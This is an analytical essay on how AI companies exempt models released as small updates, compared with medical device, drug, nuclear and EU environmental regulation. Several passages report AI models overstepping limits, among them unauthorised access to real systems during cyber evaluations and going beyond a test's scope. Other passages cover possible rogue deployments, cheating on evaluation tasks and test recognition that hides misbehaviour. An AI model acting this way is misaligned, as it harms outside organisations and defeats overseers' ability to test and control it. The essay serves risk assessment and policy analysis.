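How long such a forecast can last depends on how fast models improve. The 20-hour ceiling was 7.4 times the measured time horizon, or 2.9 doublings. METR had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months over the long run and every four months more recently. At the four-month rate, a typical model would take almost a year to reach the ceiling. If the doubling time fell to two months, it would take less than six months.

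Despite its GPT-5 conclusion, METR spent about two weeks testing Codex-Max. A look-ahead conclusion is more useful for releases that an outside assessor can't cover. METR measured time horizons for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 during the six months, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no separate evaluation report for any of them. METR's next evaluation report on an OpenAI model covered GPT-5.6 Sol and came out on June 26, 2026, about five weeks after the six months ended.

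By then, measurement error had become much larger. METR (2026) estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust, so they can't show whether OpenAI's models had stayed below the 20-hour ceiling. METR's tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours anyway, so METR might not be able to tell if a model passed the ceiling.

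METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. This is weaker evidence than METR had in November 2025, when it measured that a model was on trend before projecting the trend forward. For Sol, METR used the trend partly in place of a measurement. METR's summary did not extend its conclusion to later models.

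The same month, METR (2026) tried and failed to find a quick upper limit for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 using 38 of METR's own hardest software tasks. The results were consistent with a roughly on-trend improvement, but METR would have needed more hard tasks to set a limit through testing alone. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

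In late 2025, METR announced plans to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, rather than tying assessments to particular models (METR, 2025). It tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. Developers can't avoid this kind of assessment by making each release a small one, because the schedule doesn't depend on releases. But participation was voluntary, and any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing.

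METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust against attempts to stop them. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it did not present its conclusion as clearing later models. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

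## What happened with models released as small updates

Companies have released many models as minor updates, or as weaker versions of a model they had already tested. In several cases, later evidence made the models look riskier than they had at release, but seldom because the company had misjudged how much capability had improved.

### Two updates from 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. It later explained that the model did not surpass its reasoning model o3, and in May it published some safety scores.

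OpenAI may well have been right about capability, but that comparison is weak evidence about behaviour. Before the end of April, the safety researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave more misaligned answers than the older GPT-4o after both were fine-tuned on insecure code. This doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was dangerous as sold, but it was relevant to the release because customers could fine-tune the model too.

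Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. The reference model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had fully assessed less than three months earlier. Opus 4.1 was below both of Anthropic's limits, so the policy required no further tests. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway to track progress and check its assumptions, and published the results.

Without those voluntary tests, outsiders would know nothing about how Opus 4.1 compared with Opus 4 on dangerous abilities. But the tests also meant that Anthropic didn't use the exemption in full, so the release of Opus 4.1 is a poor trial of the exemption.

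### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model "clearly exceeding" Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold for automated AI research. For a model that did cross it, Anthropic would also have needed a written case explaining the risks from misaligned goals and how it had reduced them.

Anthropic applied the promise to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, publishing the report even though its staff had concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. The promise therefore served as a backup in case staff were wrong about the threshold. The word "clearly" would have mattered more for a model only somewhat better than Opus 4.5, but two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its policy around regular Risk Reports.

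Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 has a three-part argument. The first part covers what to expect from the model, given experience with earlier models and the incentives in its training. The second assesses its alignment. In the third, Anthropic argues that the model could not have undermined that assessment, partly because it was not reliable enough at complex tasks. Only the first part depends mainly on similarity to earlier models.

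In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity evaluation in January. Neither the tests nor the comparison had revealed this. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it was one of four such incidents involving Claude models. In each case, the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the internet.

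The instructions gave the model some reason to think its targets were not real, so the incident is stronger evidence of the limits of testing than of bad intent. It happened during an evaluation, before the sabotage report came out, and Anthropic didn't find it for about seven months. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million of these that an initial scan had flagged. More tests on Opus 4.6 in February would not have helped unless somebody had also examined the records properly.

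### Models weaker than one already analysed

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public while limiting a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 on several important benchmarks but fell short of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic tracks such gains on an index called the AECI, which combines results from many benchmarks. Up to Opus 4.6, the trend for its best models was a gain of about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the trend line, within the error bars, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 did not advance the capability frontier, because Mythos Preview already scored higher.

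That was true of Anthropic's models as a group, but the best Claude model available to ordinary customers had just improved. Comparing a weaker model with a restricted one is a sound way to judge what the weaker model can do, but not how much harm the weaker model could cause in public use, because part of the case for releasing the restricted model is that few people can use it.

The clearance of Mythos Preview was also qualified. Anthropic rated the model's overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It considered the errors it had made in its own safety work tolerable for a model of this ability, but warned that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. A later model that was only slightly more capable could therefore need more careful safety work than Mythos Preview received.

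Claude Mythos 5 was a small update to Mythos Preview, at least in cybersecurity. Anthropic found that it scored "only modestly above" Mythos Preview on skills such as developing exploits, though far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. On August 4, 2026, AISI published a report on tests in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time, and ran the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

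The modest gain in cyber scores didn't indicate that this would happen. Mythos 5 didn't necessarily behave worse than its predecessor. To find out, testers would have to give both models the same challenge with the same access.

#### Claude Opus 5 and a borrowed rating

Companies also use a stronger model's results to clear a weaker one. Google has relied on tests of a larger sibling in the model cards of some smaller Gemini models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 24, 2026, contains an unusually explicit version of the argument. Anthropic reasoned as follows:

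1. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable model for general use.
2. Fable 5 poses very low alignment risk.
3. Opus 5 has no new worrying alignment properties, and its ability to act covertly doesn't reduce confidence in the assessment.
4. Opus 5 therefore also poses very low alignment risk.

This argument is better than one that only compares benchmark scores, because its third step depends on tests of Opus 5 itself. It also avoids the problem with using Mythos Preview as a reference, because Fable 5 was already in general use.

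But the second step soon looked less secure. On July 30, six days after the system card, Anthropic disclosed the first three of its four cybersecurity incidents. AISI's report on Mythos 5, the restricted counterpart of Fable 5, followed on August 4. By mid-August, Anthropic had published a Risk Report rating misalignment risk "low" instead of "very low".

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty rather than new evidence. Even so, Opus 5's rating was based on that of a model whose risk looked less certain three weeks later. The European Code requires companies to revisit an exemption when the reference model no longer qualifies as one, but there is no such requirement for a rating in a system card.

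### How the August Risk Report treated other models

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the period up to July 15, 2026, and concentrates on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one that Anthropic calls Model 2. It discusses the danger of misalignment in high-stakes settings for almost 60 pages before the section "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2", which is about a page long.

This is reasonable if danger rises with capability, because a convincing argument about the strongest models then also covers weaker ones. It is less reasonable for misalignment, because a weaker model can have worse tendencies. The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which was far less capable than either of the two main models. Anthropic also lists as one limitation of its analysis that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would weaken any inference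 from older models to newer ones.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that Opus 5 came out nine days after the cut-off date. It could therefore be in public use for almost seven months before a Risk Report covers it. Until then, its system card is the main public account of its risks.

Anthropic did examine Model 2 closely, although the model was only a small advance by the company's general measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, collected the main figures:

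| Measure | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over Mythos 5 on the AECI | – | – | 1.5 points |
| Test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers | 54.8% | 50.3% | 62.8% |

A lead of 1.5 points equals about six weeks of progress at 13.6 points a year. But on the test closest to automated AI research, Model 2 scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5 and 8 points higher than Mythos 5's predecessor, Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspected that the AECI understated Model 2's capabilities because Anthropic had built the model for internal work and hadn't given it a wide range of general skills.

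Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it was also less confident in its assessment than in those of earlier Risk Reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in capability. A rule that exempted internal models on the basis of those tests would have exempted Model 2.

An outside review of the misalignment chapter provides only limited reassurance. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Because the reviewers worked only from the company's account, they could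 test its reasoning about Mythos 5 and Model 2 but could not independently discover a problem in one of the other models.

### Updates in the autumn of 2026

Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1. Anthropic found it more robust than any of its earlier models on an external test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. But in an automated audit, it showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than an earlier Opus model.

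On a test of how well models can run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic considered the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets.

Matching scores on alignment tests are also hard to interpret if the newer model is better at recognising a test. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Suppose, for illustration, that two models each misbehave in 5% of tests, but never in tests they recognise. If the older model recognises 10% of the tests, it misbehaves in 5.6% of the rest. If the newer one recognises 40%, it misbehaves in 8.3% of the rest. Testers who compare only the overall scores would miss this difference. In practice,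 though, a model that recognises a test may behave no differently.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 in November. The system card updates the company's assessment of alignment risk, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the update a "delta", an account of what has changed. A delta avoids repetition and is easy to read alongside the previous assessment. But after several such updates, readers have to add up the changes themselves, unless the next Risk Report does it for them.

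### A threshold met by the company but not by the model

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The day before, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model had not. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how the company's position changed as it prepared to sell shares to the public:

| Date | Document | Position |
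|---|---|---|
| August | Risk Report | leading indicators point to an acceleration of less than twofold |
| October 26 | share prospectus | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | first amendment | it had missed one before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | the model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
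| November 10 | second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

The two November judgements are compatible because a model can meet the threshold in two ways. One is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic didn't think Mythos 5.2 was close to that.

The other is that AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they otherwise would. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic can meet this condition by either observing or expecting such a doubling. In the second amendment, it relied on expectation, citing future models and its "overall rate of progress" rather than observations of current models.

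Nobody can measure a rate of progress from a single model. As a rough illustration, a company that releases a model every six weeks and follows the AECI trend of 13.6 points a year gains about 1.6 points per model. At twice that pace, it would gain about 3.1. A single model would then be only 1.6 points above its expected score, not much more than the 1.0 point that Anthropic treated as within the error bars for Opus 4.7. After a year, the company would be almost 14 points ahead of the old trend, which would be easy to detect.

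A reviewer might correctly judge each model in that series to be a minor advance on the one before. The acceleration would show up only when someone put the results together. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline would show the total gain, but staff would also have to record how long the gain had taken.

Even the whole series may not show whether a threshold has been crossed. METR reviewed the unredacted version of the August Risk Report's section on automated research. It calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, 1.5% short of double. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

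A company that acts on its expectations can respond sooner than one that waits for clear results, because benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place. But outsiders can check much less when a company relies on expectations. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not disclose them, because Anthropic had redacted them to avoid helping other developers.

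Anthropic made the announcement in its prospectus, where it may have applied a lower standard of proof than in a system card, because a company about to sell shares has a legal interest in disclosing a risk before it materialises. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied and promised further reports.

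### The pause announced on November 30

Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was slowing down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies needed to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. Anthropic took three measures, each with a different trigger.

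| Measure | What it applies to | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on general releases | "new advanced" models | no end date reported |
| Delay in pretraining | Anthropic's next model | at least six weeks |
| Wait before using a model for capabilities research | each model that "advances the frontier" | 14 days |

Anthropic's pause on releases doesn't appear to depend on how a new model compares with those already released. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the pause covers the general release of new advanced models and is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. On a literal reading, Anthropic would hold back even an advanced model that was no better than Fable 5.2. But "advanced" could mean more capable than anything released so far, in which case Anthropic could still release an update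 like Opus 4.7. The pause also seems to allow Anthropic to offer a model to selected partners, as it did with Mythos Preview, since that isn't a general release.

The pretraining delay doesn't involve a comparison either, since it applies to one particular model. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei described the decision as proactive and not a response to an incident. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

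The 14-day wait does depend on a comparison, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. After training such a model, Anthropic will wait before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. If any advance counts, however small, dividing a large improvement into small ones would not avoid the wait and would only make it more frequent. A model like Opus 4.7, which Anthropic says did not advance the frontier, would be exempt.

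Amodei also wants lawmakers to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Nolan writes that this would apply to a "significantly more powerful" model. Under that wording, a model could again improve by some margin without triggering the wait, so lawmakers would also have to decide whether to compare it with the most recent model or with the last one that had completed a wait.

### What the public record can't show

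None of these cases shows that a comparison exemption led to serious harm. The cybersecurity incidents happened during evaluations, not because a company had skipped one. Opus 4.1, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 all had at least some tests of their own.

That also limits what we can learn from them about exemptions. The most informative case would be a model that a company released with almost no testing and that outsiders later examined thoroughly. GPT-4.1 comes closest, but its developer published some results, and the worrying finding concerned versions that researchers had retrained. Companies usually leave no public record when they decide that an update needs no assessment, so the exemptions most likely to go wrong are also the hardest to find.

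Too few cases are known to establish that exemptions are safe. Even if eight exempt models had all turned out harmless, the true share of harmful ones could be as high as 31%, with 95% confidence. The known cases are also not a random sample, because companies publish more about their best-known releases.

Internal models are even harder to track. The public learned about Model 2 from a Risk Report that Anthropic chose to make detailed. It has no way to count the internal models that companies don't describe publicly.

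The short time since release also limits the evidence on Mythos 5.2, which had been available for less than four weeks in early December 2026. Anthropic needed about seven months to find the January incident in its own records, even with access to transcripts that outsiders can't see.

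## How other regulated fields handle chains of small changes

The public record of AI releases is too short to show whether long chains of exempt models tend to go wrong. Regulators of medical devices, drugs, nuclear plants and land use have dealt with similar chains for decades. American device makers have built very long chains, and at least one led to a hip implant that failed far too often. Statisticians have simulated such chains for drugs, while nuclear regulators and European judges have tried to make sure that someone considers the small changes together.

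### Medical devices cleared by comparison

In the United States, a company can often sell a medical device without a clinical trial if it shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This process is called 510(k) clearance, after a section of the law. The older device, called the predicate, has the same role as a reference model. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* explains that the new device must be at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

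Substantial equivalence review is the normal route to market for medical devices that need any review. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) put its share at 98%. Almost all the rest go through premarket approval, a stricter process that normally requires clinical data.

In principle, a new medical device must be at least as safe as its predicate, the device it is compared with, so the margin is zero, as in California's 2024 bill. But the baseline is rolling, because a device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared by comparison can become the predicate for the next one. A zero margin would stop small losses of safety from adding up if FDA measured the safety of every device directly. But a company can instead argue from similarities in design and materials, and similar designs can fail at very different rates.

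#### The ancestry of one hip implant

In 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ancestry of the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip made by DePuy, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found 95 different devices. The main steps were:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 1976 | Surgeons use three early metal-on-metal hips: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash |
| August 2005 | FDA clears DePuy's ASR cup by comparison with newer metal hips and parts |
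| 2008 | FDA clears the ASR XL by comparison with seven devices, including the 2005 ASR cup |
| August 2010 | DePuy starts a voluntary recall of the ASR XL |

The chain starts with the three early hip implants. Their makers had stopped selling them long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other implants. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) quotes Ardaugh and colleagues' conclusion that the new device "was never shown to be safe and effective".

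The surviving paperwork shows how little a company had to prove at each step. In its *510(k) Summary* (2005) for the ASR cup, DePuy claimed equivalence based on similarities in design, materials and intended use. Three years later, it listed that cup among the predicates for the ASR XL, according to a copy of the FDA record kept by the firm Innolitics.

DePuy also compared the ASR XL with several predicates. Its surface, metal-on-metal joint and large head each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues called this a "split predicate". An AI developer could do much the same by matching a new model's knowledge of biology to one cleared model and its control of laboratory equipment to another. The new model might be no better than its predecessors at either skill, yet still be the first able to carry out an experiment from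 start to finish. A rule can prevent this by requiring developers to compare each new model with a single reference model.

FDA let high-risk implants through because Congress had temporarily allowed some high-risk device types to use the easier route. Many devices were already on sale when Congress set up the system in 1976. In 1990 Congress told FDA to schedule the end of the temporary allowance, but FDA still hadn't finished in December 2012. The European Code's concession for older models has no end date either, but it excludes models whose risks a company has reason to think are unacceptable.

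American law was more lenient about known problems. A device could remain a predicate after a voluntary recall unless FDA had ordered it off the market or a court had ruled against it. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) reports that metal-on-metal hips often had repair surgery rates at least four times those of traditional hips.

#### Recalled predicates and later recalls

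In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), Kushal Kadakia and colleagues examined how common the problem is beyond one faulty hip implant. They started with all 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall, FDA's most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

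The team then looked at later devices that FDA had cleared by comparison with the recalled ones. These descendants were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall themselves (95% interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

This is a strong association, but it doesn't prove that the choice of predicate caused the later recalls. Some kinds of device are harder to make safe, and matching may not have removed that difference. FDA and manufacturers may also watch devices related to a recalled one more closely and so find more faults. A sixfold ratio can still mean a low absolute risk. Kadakia and colleagues tested whether a flawed predicate is a warning sign, not whether a long chain is more dangerous than a short one.

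The study probably misses some serious failures because it counts only Class I recalls. The ASR XL recall was Class II (FDA, *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*, 2011), so it would not have counted even if it had happened during the years studied.

Checking a whole ancestry is also a lot of work. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited only one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165 ancestors. These ancestor counts are too low, because the records for 128 devices didn't identify their predicates. An AI company that released a model every six weeks could build a seven-generation chain in ten months.

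#### Whether to repair or replace the process

FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent adviser to the government, to review 510(k). The chair of the institute's committee summarized its 2011 findings for the Senate in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (Challoner, 2011). The committee found that 510(k) was, with some exceptions, not intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and that FDA could not make it do so while the standard remained equivalence to any previously cleared device. The committee wanted Congress to replace 510(k) with a system that followed devices throughout their use, once FDA had gathered enough information to design it.

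FDA disagreed. California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process* quotes Jeffrey Shuren, who ran FDA's device centre, as saying that 510(k) "should not be eliminated". He was open to other proposals, and said that many of the findings matched changes FDA was already making. Shapiro later defended equivalence as the right approach for most devices. Reviewers do more than check for similarity. They must consider whether technical differences affect safety, and can ask for performance data.

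The process is still in place. FDA has since drafted advice on choosing a predicate, but said its four recommended practices wouldn't change the legal standard.

The committee's argument applies to AI with little change, and it implies that the conditions a reference model must meet matter at least as much as the margin.

The medical device record is a weaker guide to how fast danger might grow along a chain of AI models. Makers of hip implants try to match the safety of an older implant, and any loss of safety is accidental. AI developers want each model to be more capable, so the changes along a chain tend to add up to greater capability even when every test is accurate.

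Feedback also lags further behind releases in AI. According to Ardaugh and colleagues, the ASR's high failure rate became visible in Australia's national joint registry after nine months. An AI company on a six-week schedule would have released six more models by then. However, the company can withdraw a closed model in minutes, whereas a surgeon has to operate again to remove a hip implant.

### Bio-creep in drug trials

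Once an effective drug exists, doctors may be unable to justify giving some patients a placebo. They can instead compare the new drug with the old one in a non-inferiority trial, which is where the test described earlier for AI models comes from. A new drug can pass even if it is slightly worse than the old one, so if each drug that passes becomes the comparator for the next trial, the series could end with a drug that barely works. Statisticians call this bio-creep. *Non-inferiority trials* (D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan, 2003) warned about it.

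Suppose 40% of patients recover without treatment and 60% recover with drug A. If each of five successive new drugs were 4 percentage points worse than the one before, the fifth would be no better than no treatment, even though every drop was within a 5-point margin.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated when bio-creep would happen. They varied how effective the new drugs were and how that changed over time, which drug served as the comparator, how the analysis handled uncertainty about the comparator's effect, and whether that effect changed between trials. Bio-creep was rare except when the comparator's effect changed between trials.

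A simple calculation helps explain why it might be rare. If a trial is just large enough for an equally good drug to pass 80% of the time, using the same one-sided 5% test as in the earlier AI example, a drug that is really 4 points worse passes only about 13% of the time. If companies tried one such drug at each step, the chance of five passing in a row would be about 1 in 30,000. Some new drugs are also better than the old ones, which counteracts the decline.

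Neither protection is as strong for AI. A drug company can't adjust a molecule until it is exactly 3 points worse than its rival, and would have no reason to. An AI company can measure a model repeatedly during training and release a version that is 3 points better at a dangerous task. It can also afford a much larger test if the questions are cheap to mark:

| Questions per model | Chance that a model 3 points better passes | Chance that five in a row pass |
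|---|---|---|
| about 1,200 | 26% | 0.1% |
| about 12,000 | 93% | 71% |

The five models together gain 15 points, three times the margin. A larger test is still better, because it identifies models outside the margin more reliably. But it also gives a developer more control over how much of the margin to use. The drug trials' imprecision gave them some protection against this, so a fixed baseline matters more under a rule with precise tests.

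The exception in the simulation matters even more. Trial designers assume that the old drug works as well now as it did in the trials that showed it was effective, which is called the constancy assumption. Suppose an antibiotic used to add 20 percentage points to the recovery rate but now adds only 8 because bacteria have become resistant to it. Even if a trial correctly finds that a new drug is 5 points worse than this antibiotic, the new drug adds only 3 points.

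The equivalent assumption routinely fails for AI models, because better tools and prompts keep raising what an old model can do. Everson-Stewart and Emerson thus found bio-creep under conditions that are usual for AI. Their study was a simulation, so it can't establish how often real drugs have declined in this way.

AI testers have one advantage over doctors. They can retest an old model to get a fresh comparison without harming anyone, while withholding an effective drug from patients for the same purpose may be unethical.

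### Nuclear plants and the running total

American nuclear operators can ask to change a plant's design or operation in ways that make an accident slightly more likely. Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first issued in 1998, describes one way to justify such a change. The third revision is NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018).

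The method relies on a probabilistic risk assessment of the plant. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs and how likely the safety systems are to fail, and add up the sequences that would damage the reactor core. The result is the core-damage frequency. They run the calculation with and without the proposed change and compare the increase with these limits:

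| Increase in core-damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| below 1 in 1,000,000 | considers it, normally without asking for the plant's total |
| from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| above 1 in 100,000 | would not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, each ten times stricter, covers large early releases of radioactive material, which could harm people before an evacuation. An operator has to satisfy both sets.

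The baseline is rolling in one sense, because operators measure each increase in risk from the plant as it now stands. But approval of larger increases also depends on the plant's total risk. Suppose a plant starts at 4 in 100,000, and its operator proposes successive changes that each add 0.9 in 100,000. After six changes the total is 9.4 in 100,000. The seventh would raise it to 10.3, above the limit of 1 in 10,000, so the NRC would reject that change even though it is the same size as the others.

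Very small increases could still add up. If each change added only 0.9 in 1,000,000, the 67th would take the total past the same limit, and the NRC wouldn't normally ask for the total along the way. Under the guide, operators should therefore also track the cumulative effect of their changes. Their risk model should reflect past changes, and with each new request they should list any others submitted for approval that the model doesn't yet include. The list gives the calculated effect of each change, any non-numerical arguments the operator made, and the results of monitoring. If the total looks considerably higher than 1 in 10,000, the operator should look for ways to reduce it.

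Operators can submit several changes together, but they have to evaluate each one as well as the combination. They can't offset an increase in risk from a fairly common fault with a reduction in risk from a rare earthquake. A company that averages an AI model's scores across biology and hacking makes the same kind of trade.

The NRC considered allowing larger increases. It allowed only small ones because its calculations were uncertain and because new safety problems kept emerging, even in a mature industry. Both reasons apply more strongly to AI.

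Operators may use a method other than the guide's if they can justify it, and the guide doesn't cover changes they can make without the NRC's approval. Its risk limits also apply to each reactor separately. If 100 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, the country could expect one damaged core per century. An AI rule that gave every company its own allowance would also fail to limit the total risk. The guide is better evidence of how experienced engineers chose to handle small increases in risk than of how well their solution works.

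AI developers could copy the structure fairly easily by keeping a cumulative allowance for each dangerous field and sending the record to whoever reviews the next release, but they can't copy the unit of measurement. Nuclear engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a model with a given score would help someone cause a disaster, and such figures would be harder to produce because attackers look for the weakest point. Even for reactors, the NRC accepts that engineers can't explicitly calculate the influence of factors such as organisational performance. An AI company would have to keep its total in test scores and replace the scale whenever its tests became too easy.

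### Small projects under European environmental law

Courts have also considered the risk that many exempt projects will together do serious damage. A 1985 European directive required governments to assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment before approving them. For some types of project, governments could set thresholds for which ones needed an assessment. Ireland set its thresholds by area: 50 hectares for peat extraction, 70 for new forests and 100 for land reclamation.

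The European Commission took Ireland to court and won on these three types. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999) in Commission v Ireland, case C-392/96, found two faults with the thresholds. Ireland had considered only a project's size, although even a small project can do great harm in a sensitive place. It had also left developers able to avoid an assessment by splitting projects up.

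Some of the evidence came from the Burren, a limestone area in the west of Ireland that is rich in rare plants and ancient remains. A 1996 survey recorded 59 new reclamation sites there, covering 256 hectares. The average site was just over 4 hectares, far below the threshold, and the authorities had assessed none of them. They had also never assessed a peat project, although machines had turned small-scale peat cutting into an industry. At Clonfinane Bog, a project covered less than 50 hectares when it started in 1994, but had passed that size by the time anyone asked about an assessment in 1996.

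Ireland's rule for forests included a cumulative limit, which required an applicant to count any adjacent land it had planted in the previous three years. But different developers could each plant just under the 70-hectare threshold side by side, and together cover a whole conservation area without an assessment. Risk creep between AI companies gets around a fixed baseline in the same way.

Ireland replied that the Commission hadn't proved actual abuse, and that 250 hectares was a tiny part of the Burren's 30,000. It also argued that assessments would cost more than small peat cutters could earn. The judges held that the Commission didn't need to wait for harm, since the defect was in the wording of the law and the directive's purpose was to prevent damage. A threshold can help officials decide which projects to examine, but it can't exempt practically all projects of one type unless those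 projects, "when viewed as a whole", are unlikely to have significant effects.

The Commission lost part of its case because it didn't show that grazing counted as a "project" under the directive, though it did show that sheep farming had grown without restraint and might be doing damage. A rule with sound thresholds can still miss a harmful trend if its definitions don't cover it. Something similar happens in AI if a rule applies only to new models and a company improves an existing one through better tools.

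By the time of the judgment, the EU had already amended the directive to require governments to consider the combined effects of projects. *Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), a collection of EU court rulings, has a section on project splitting and cumulative effects. Ireland has kept thresholds but also examines projects case by case. Fieldfisher's *Report on Thresholds and Criteria in Respect of Projects* (2025) covers this practice.

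The ruling interprets one environmental directive and doesn't govern AI exemptions, but its test would be useful to an AI regulator. Once or twice a year, officials could assess whether all the releases that companies had exempted, including those from different developers, had together significantly increased the danger. They could also reject a badly worded exemption before anyone was hurt.

Small changes are harder to add up for AI models than for land. Land is measured in hectares, while AI capability has no agreed unit. A surveyor can find a bulldozed field that its owner didn't report, but outsiders may never learn about a model that a company uses only internally. Areas can also be added together, whereas two models that each score 60 on a test don't amount to one that scores 120.

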